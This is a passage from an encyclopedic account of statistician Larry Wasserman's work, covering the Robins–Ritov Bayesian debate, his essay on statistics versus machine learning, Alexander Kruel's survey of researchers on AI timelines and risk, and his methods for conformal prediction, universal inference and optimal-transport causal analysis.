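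Robins and Wasserman agreed that smoothness helps when there are few measurements. With 100,000 measurements, hardly any two patients are close to each other, so the prior would help only if it made the illness rate extremely smooth, which would bias the answer. They also agreed that reducing the data to one number works, but found it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away.

They also considered a prior that links θ to π, which looks like the natural Bayesian solution. A statistician who groups the hospital's patients by their probability of being tested finds a rate of 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and gets the right average without knowing anything about frailty. The statistician could also reasonably suspect that whoever wrote the rule gave higher probabilities to patients who seemed ill. Robins and Ritov replied by supposing that the Bayesian first asks the people who wrote the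 rule for everything they believe about who is ill. Under certain conditions, the probabilities then give no further information about illness, and an honest prior shouldn't depend on them.

A Bayesian who uses them anyway does so only to get good error rates. Robins and Wasserman called this "frequentist pursuit" and wrote: "There is nothing wrong with it, but why bother?" Sims rejected the label in the comments on *Normal Deviate*. In a passage that a reader quoted under Mayo's post *Frequentist Pursuit* (2012), he wrote that he had ignored some information for simplicity, not to imitate a frequentist, and that his method still improved on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

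The two sides agreed on most of the mathematics but disagreed about what a Bayesian would do without prompting. The argument is strong against strict subjective Bayesians, whose priors must express only their real beliefs, but weaker against the many Bayesians who choose priors partly for how well they perform. Wasserman had once defended that practice in his review of default priors with Kass.

Later writers have continued to discuss the example. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a long blog post that works through it, credits Wasserman with making it popular. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) adapts the blog's version to medical and social experiments, where the researcher sets the probabilities and so knows them. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) calls a closely related problem easy for a frequentist and "almost impossible"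 for a subjective Bayesian. The example also reached readers outside the profession. *The trouble with Bayes*, a draft essay for the online forum LessWrong, says its author had dismissed earlier results against Bayesian methods as mathematical pathologies but could not ignore one example on Wasserman's blog.

Wasserman softened his position on a related point. In 2008 he had written that randomised experiments, data-splitting and other methods that deliberately add randomness "don't really have a place in Bayesian inference". In 2013 he granted that randomisation helps a Bayesian by making the posterior less sensitive to the prior. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician at Columbia University, published the two passages together under the title *Progress!* (2013).

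### Statistics and machine learning

In February 2013 Wasserman posted *Rise of the Machines*, an essay he had written for the fiftieth anniversary of COPSS. He defined statistics and machine learning in identical words, as the science of learning from data. He warned that statistics departments that ignored machine learning might end up "in the rubble of an outdated, antiquated field".

Much of the essay is about how quickly the two fields publish. A statistician might spend years on one paper, while machine learning researchers all face the same few conference deadlines and then referee one another's work promptly. Wasserman admitted that this produces some rushed papers, but thought the advantages were greater. On hiring committees in both fields, he had seen machine learning students apply with many papers on many topics, while statistics students had little more than a few papers that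 bore "their advisor's footprint". He wanted statistics departments to drop some classical topics from their courses and teach optimisation, graphical models and other modern subjects. He also named ten research areas, including deep learning, that statisticians mostly left to others.

Wasserman thought statisticians should also adopt a stricter standard for calling a problem solved. To fit a mixture of normal distributions, they typically use an algorithm that increases the likelihood step by step but may stop short of the maximum. They regard the problem as solved, though Wasserman called the method "a shot in the dark". In machine learning, a solution means an algorithm that provably finishes in reasonable time, with a theorem stating how much data it needs for a given accuracy.

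In return, statisticians could find out when popular methods work. One of his examples was a million web pages with pictures of cats and dogs, of which a person has labelled only 100. Many researchers had proposed ways to learn from the other 999,900. Wasserman and two colleagues proved that unlabelled data can greatly speed up learning when the data lie close to a simple, low-dimensional shape and the outcome varies smoothly along it. If each example has 20 measurements but the shape is one-dimensional, halving the error takes about three times as many labelled examples with the unlabelled data, and can take more than 700 times as many without it. He and other colleagues also studied how accurately any method can recover such a shape from noisy points. With normally distributed noise, the error shrinks only at the rate 1/log n, so a researcher with a thousand points needs a million to halve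 it.

*Wasserman on Stats vs ML, and previous comparisons*, a 2013 blog post, was favorable to Wasserman's essay but agreed with another reader that it went a little easy on machine learning. A commenter on Wasserman's own post asked how many conference papers used advanced theory to reach any new insight. Wasserman said he didn't know, and that one could ask the same about statistics journals. The commenter then suggested replacing both with a public archive that allowed comments, which Wasserman called a "good point".

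He had already proposed something similar. In "A World Without Referees", a short essay from 2012, he argued that scientists should abandon peer review, post their papers openly and let readers comment on them. That doesn't fit easily with *Rise of the Machines*, which defends conference papers partly on the ground that their rejection rate is about as high as that of the main statistics journals. In both essays he complains that the journals are too slow. Open posting removes the delay, but a busy reader or a hiring committee would still need some way to decide which papers deserve attention.

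### The Kruel interviews

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, sent researchers a set of questions about the future and risks of AI. In the latest version, he asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He asked how much harder it would then be to build something substantially better, and whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research. He also asked how likely a roughly human-level AI was to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years. The last topic was risk, where he asked how important it was to study the dangers beforehand, and how likely it was that a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe would cause human extinction within 100 years.

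XiXiDu interviewed Wasserman for a series on AI risk. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, lists the interview among those that never appeared on LessWrong itself. Wasserman's answers could not be checked, and the published summaries of the series don't quote him.

According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 experts, 20 of whom gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Their median forecasts were 2025, 2035 and 2070. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date by which human-level AI was more likely than not is 2031 for the interviewees who worked on artificial general intelligence, and 2062 for the other AI researchers. Most respondents thought it implausible that human-level AI would lead to human extinction. Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea ludicrous, while Michael Dyer was certain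 that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

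## Prediction and testing with few assumptions, 2013 to 2026

In a 2011 paper, Wasserman argued that scientists need methods that assume very little. He and his colleagues later built several, which usually gave wider intervals or weaker tests than methods that assume more. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in May 2016 as one of 84 new members. Rea reported that Wasserman was then rebuilding high-dimensional regression on distribution-free methods, so that scientists could judge the accuracy of their predictions without being misled by wrong assumptions.

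### Conformal prediction

The main tool was *conformal prediction*, which turns any prediction rule into prediction sets with guaranteed average coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues in London developed it starting in the late 1990s. Vovk and Gammerman described it in a 2005 book with Glenn Shafer, whose belief functions had been the subject of Wasserman's thesis.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a new patient will stay. The simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, has four steps:

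1. Set aside 99 past patients and fit a prediction rule to the others. The rule can be anything from a straight line to a neural network.
2. Use the rule to predict the stay of each of the 99, and record the absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 3 days.
4. Predict the new patient's stay, then add and subtract 3 days. If the prediction is 7 days, the interval runs from 4 to 10.

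This interval has at least 90% coverage. With the new patient's error, there are 100 errors in total. If the patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval misses only if the new error is among the ten largest, which has a probability of at most 10%.

Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't require a normal distribution or a correct model. A poor prediction rule makes larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but the coverage is the same. The guarantee can fail if new patients differ systematically from past ones, for example because the hospital has changed its discharge policy.

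Vovk's group had already proved the coverage guarantee. Wasserman, his Carnegie Mellon colleague Jing Lei and their co-authors mostly studied how small the prediction sets could be. In 2013, Wasserman, Lei and James Robins built sets from a density estimate and showed that these are close to the smallest possible if the density is smooth. If it isn't, the sets may be larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

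"Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression" (2018), which Lei and Wasserman wrote with three colleagues, gave a similar result for regression with many variables. If the fitted rule is accurate and stable and the errors are well behaved, the conformal interval is nearly as short as one built by someone who knows the true relationship. So an analyst with a good model and plenty of data can guard against the model being wrong without making the interval much longer.

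The 2018 paper also proposed a way to measure how much a variable matters. To measure the importance of blood pressure, the hospital fits its rule on half the data, once with blood pressure and once without, and compares the two sets of errors on the other half. The coin-tossing argument from Wasserman's reply to Spanos then gives an interval for the median difference without assuming a model. If two variables carry the same information, however, dropping either one barely increases the errors, so both look unimportant. Verdinelli and Wasserman later proposed a modified measure to reduce this problem.

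### Coverage for each patient

The 90% guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 80% of patients are routine cases whose errors never exceed 2 days, while the other 20% are complex cases whose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 6 days. An interval of plus or minus 3 days covers every routine patient but only half of the complex ones. Coverage averages 90%, but a doctor can't rely on that figure for a complex patient.

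Coverage of 90% for every possible patient record would be better, but no useful method can guarantee it without further assumptions. Vovk published a proof in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman published another in 2014. If the records include a continuous measurement, no past patient matches the new one exactly. Patients with extremely similar records might stay 3 days or 300, and the data will almost certainly include none of these patients if the range of similar records is narrow enough. An interval with guaranteed coverage for every record and every distribution therefore has to allow for any length of stay, which makes its average length infinite.

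Coverage within a few large groups is still possible. If the hospital calibrates routine and complex patients separately, the complex patients get intervals of about plus or minus 5.4 days, with 90% coverage within that group. Lei and Wasserman's 2014 method does this for regions of the data. Another remedy, from the 2018 paper, is to divide each error by an estimate of how much the outcome varies among similar cases. This usually widens the intervals where needed, but it still guarantees coverage only on average.

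### Universal inference

Hypothesis tests also depend on assumptions that may fail. The standard likelihood-ratio test compares the best fit of a full model with the best fit under the null hypothesis, and large-sample theory gives the threshold at which the ratio counts as evidence against the null. That theory requires regularity conditions, which fail even for a simple question like whether the Old Faithful waiting times come from one normal curve or a mixture of two. If there is only one curve, the second has zero weight and its mean could be anything.

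In "Universal Inference" (2020), Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan proposed a test that doesn't need these conditions. The analyst splits the data at random into two halves and fits the full model to the first half by any method, even a Bayesian one. The analyst then fits the null model to the second half by maximum likelihood, and computes

U = (likelihood of the second half under the full-model fit) / (likelihood of the second half under the null fit).

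The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if U exceeds 20.

To see why this works, suppose the null hypothesis is true and the data have density f₀. Let g be the density fitted to the first half. For a new observation x from f₀, the average value of g(x)/f₀(x) is

∫ (g(x)/f₀(x)) f₀(x) dx = ∫ g(x) dx,

taken where f₀ is positive, which is at most 1. The observations in the second half are independent, so their ratios multiply, and the average of the product is also at most 1. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20. The analyst doesn't know f₀, but the best null fit makes the second half at least as likely as f₀ does. Using it in the denominator can only make U smaller, so the probability of a false rejection is still at most 5%.

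The proof works at any sample size, but Markov's inequality gives a loose bound. Suppose the test is used to check whether the mean of normal data with known variance is zero, and the data are split into equal halves. With the allowed error rate set at 5%, the test wrongly rejects only about one time in a thousand, and it misses many real effects as a result. The matching 95% interval is roughly twice as wide as the usual one.

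Robin Dunn and the three inventors studied this loss in "Gaussian Universal Likelihood Ratio Testing". The best variant averages U over many random splits, which is valid because the expected value is still at most 1. For normal data in many dimensions, the squared radius of its confidence region is about 1.5 times that of the standard one. Timmy Tse and Anthony Davison found in 2022 that power can fall severely when the model has unknown parameters besides the one being tested. The standard test is therefore better where its conditions hold. Universal inference is most useful for mixtures and other irregular models, which often have no other test with a proven error rate.

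### Topological inference

Wasserman also worked on ways to measure uncertainty about the shape of data. As Rea noted, topological data analysis helps astronomers find filaments in the universe. A common method draws a ball around every data point and lets the balls grow, so that separate clusters merge and loops appear and later fill in. A loop that survives over a wide range of radii is probably real, but analysts had no principled way to decide how wide the range had to be. In "Confidence Sets for Persistence Diagrams" (2014), Brittany Fasy, Wasserman and four colleagues supplied a cutoff. They used subsamples of the data to estimate a distance c such that, with about 95% confidence, every part of the underlying shape lies within c of a data point. The radii at which a feature appears and disappears are then each off by at most c, so a feature that lasts longer than 2c is unlikely to be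 noise. Because a single outlier can create false features, they also developed versions based on density estimates.

### The 2026 lecture and optimal transport

Wasserman received the COPSS Distinguished Achievement Award in 2026. According to COPSS, it was called the R. A. Fisher Award until 2020. Bittel, in *Larry Wasserman to Receive the COPSS Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship*, counted him as the fourth winner from his department in eleven years, after Fienberg, Kass and Kathryn Roeder. The winner gives a lecture at the Joint Statistical Meetings (JSM), a large annual conference. Wasserman told Bittel that he would probably speak about causal inference and optimal transport, which would follow nicely from Robins's lecture the year before. JSM's programme entry, *COPSS Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship* (2026), lists the lecture as "Causal Inference Meets Optimal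 Transport", on 5 August in Boston.

*Optimal transport* is the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement of mass, as if moving piles of earth. Movement is usually measured by the average squared distance that the mass travels. The square root of the smallest possible average is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions, named after the mathematician Leonid Vaserstein.

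Suppose three untreated patients have health scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three similar treated patients have scores of 2, 3 and 4. Pairing the scores in order moves each by 1, so the average squared distance is 1, the smallest possible. Pairing 1 with 4, 2 with 3 and 3 with 2 gives an average of 11/3. For single numbers, pairing in order always minimizes this average.

This matters for causal inference because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. In the example, the treatment may have helped everyone by 1 point, or it may have helped one patient by 3 points and harmed another. The average effect is 1 point in both cases, and even a perfect experiment could not distinguish them. In *Conservative Inference for Counterfactuals*, Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) proposed using optimal transport to find and report the case with the smallest treatment effects,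 which the data determine. This gives a cautious bound, since the real effects on individuals could be larger.

### Effects at a cutoff

Schindl and Wasserman (2026), in *Distributional Discontinuity Design*, used the Wasserstein distance to study policies with a cutoff. For example, a university might give a scholarship to every applicant with an entrance score of at least 70. Applicants just below and just above 70 are much alike, so a jump in their final marks at 70 is probably an effect of the scholarship. This comparison, called *regression discontinuity*, dates from 1960 and, near the cutoff, avoids the problem of unmeasured common causes that Wasserman and his colleagues had analysed in 2003. Researchers usually compare the average marks on either side, but Schindl and Wasserman studied how the whole distribution of marks changes.

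They made four assumptions, which are close to the usual ones:

- One student's scholarship does not affect another student's marks.
- If nobody's scholarship status changed at 70, the distribution of marks would not jump there. A tutoring programme that also starts at 70 would violate this.
- There are students arbitrarily close to 70 on both sides.
- The marks have finite variance.

Let Q₀(u) be the mark that a share u of students just below the cutoff do not exceed, and let Q₁(u) be the same for students just above it. Since the cheapest plan pairs marks in order, the Wasserstein distance Ψ between the two distributions satisfies

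Ψ² = ∫₀¹ (Q₁(u) − Q₀(u))² du.

The ordinary average effect, τ, is the average of the same gap without the square. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so Ψ² is τ² plus the variance of the gap. This gives the main theorem, that Ψ is at least as large as the absolute value of τ and equals it only if the scholarship shifts every part of the distribution by the same amount.

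For example, suppose the marks are normally distributed, and the scholarship raises their mean by 3 points and their standard deviation from 4 to 8. Then Ψ² is 3² + 4² = 25, and Ψ is 5. The variance of the gap accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of Ψ², so the effect is far from uniform. If the mean had not changed, the usual analysis would have shown no effect, while Ψ would have been 4.

Ψ has no sign, so Schindl and Wasserman added a measure of direction that runs from −1, if every part of the distribution falls, to 1, if every part rises. In the example it is about 0.84 rather than 1 because the gap is negative in the bottom 23% of the distribution. This doesn't prove that the scholarship harmed the weakest students, since students may have changed places in the ranking.

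To estimate Ψ, the researcher fits curves to the data on each side of the cutoff, giving most weight to students near it, and uses the curves to estimate the two distributions at 70. Confidence intervals are harder to construct, and Schindl and Wasserman used the square of a mean, μ², to explain why. The error of the natural estimate shrinks like 1/√n if μ is not zero but like 1/n if it is, and nobody knows how to build intervals that adapt to both cases and always have the right coverage. Ψ² has the same problem when the effect is close to zero, so they deliberately made their intervals too wide there.

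They compared two such intervals in simulations with between a thousand and a million cases. The simpler one adds a fixed amount to the estimated variance, and the other starts from a confidence band around the whole gap. In small samples, the simpler interval was about a tenth as wide as the other. In large samples, it contained the true value at close to the target rate. The other interval always contained the true value too often.

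The theory behind the estimates also requires outcomes to lie within a bounded range and their density to stay above some positive level throughout it. A normal distribution meets neither condition. These requirements are fairly strong for a method from Wasserman, and they arise because the extremes of a distribution are hard to estimate. Ignoring the most extreme quantiles helped in the smaller simulations, but Ψ then no longer measures the whole change.

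The paper also covers cutoffs that change only the probability of treatment, and benefits that start to taper off at some point, such as Danish student grants that shrink as parental income rises. In all these cases the result applies only to people near the threshold, so the scholarship might affect someone with an entrance score of 90 quite differently.

### Partial interventions and changing populations

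Many causes vary in degree, and setting everyone's exposure to the same level is often unrealistic. Schindl and Wasserman (2025), in *Causal Geodesy*, studied what would happen if each person moved only part of the way to a target. If the target for air pollution is 10 units, a person exposed to 20 would be at 17.5 a quarter of the way there. Moving everyone this way follows the shortest path to the target in Wasserstein distance. An older approach reweights the population towards higher or lower exposures and can produce a curved graph of effects even when the outcome changes in a straight line with exposure. Along the Wasserstein path, any curve in the graph comes from how the outcome responds to exposure.

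The estimates become less precise near the target because fewer people have exposures that close to it. When exposures move 90% of the way to the target, the error is about what a tenth of the data would give. If a researcher assumes only that the response can't change faster than some fixed rate, the error at the target shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data. When exposures move only part of the way, the error can shrink at the usual 1/√n rate. The method also needs data on comparable people at the intermediate exposures.

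*Wasserstein Parallel Transport for Predicting the Dynamics of Statistical Systems* (2026), which Wasserman wrote with Saidi, Mena and colleagues, deals with populations that change over time. Measuring gene activity in a cell destroys the cell, so biologists can compare only whole populations at different times. If they treat one of two cell cultures that differed slightly from the start, they can't simply use the untreated culture to find out how the treated one would have developed without treatment.

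For averages, the standard solution is to add the untreated group's change to the treated group's starting level. If the untreated average rises from 10 to 14 and the treated group started at 12, the prediction is 16. Saidi and colleagues extended this to entire distributions. Their method carries the movement of the untreated cells along the shortest Wasserstein path between the two starting populations, and they proved guarantees for a fast approximation. The prediction is reliable only if the initial difference between the cultures stays stable, an assumption that biologists have to justify from their knowledge of the experiment.
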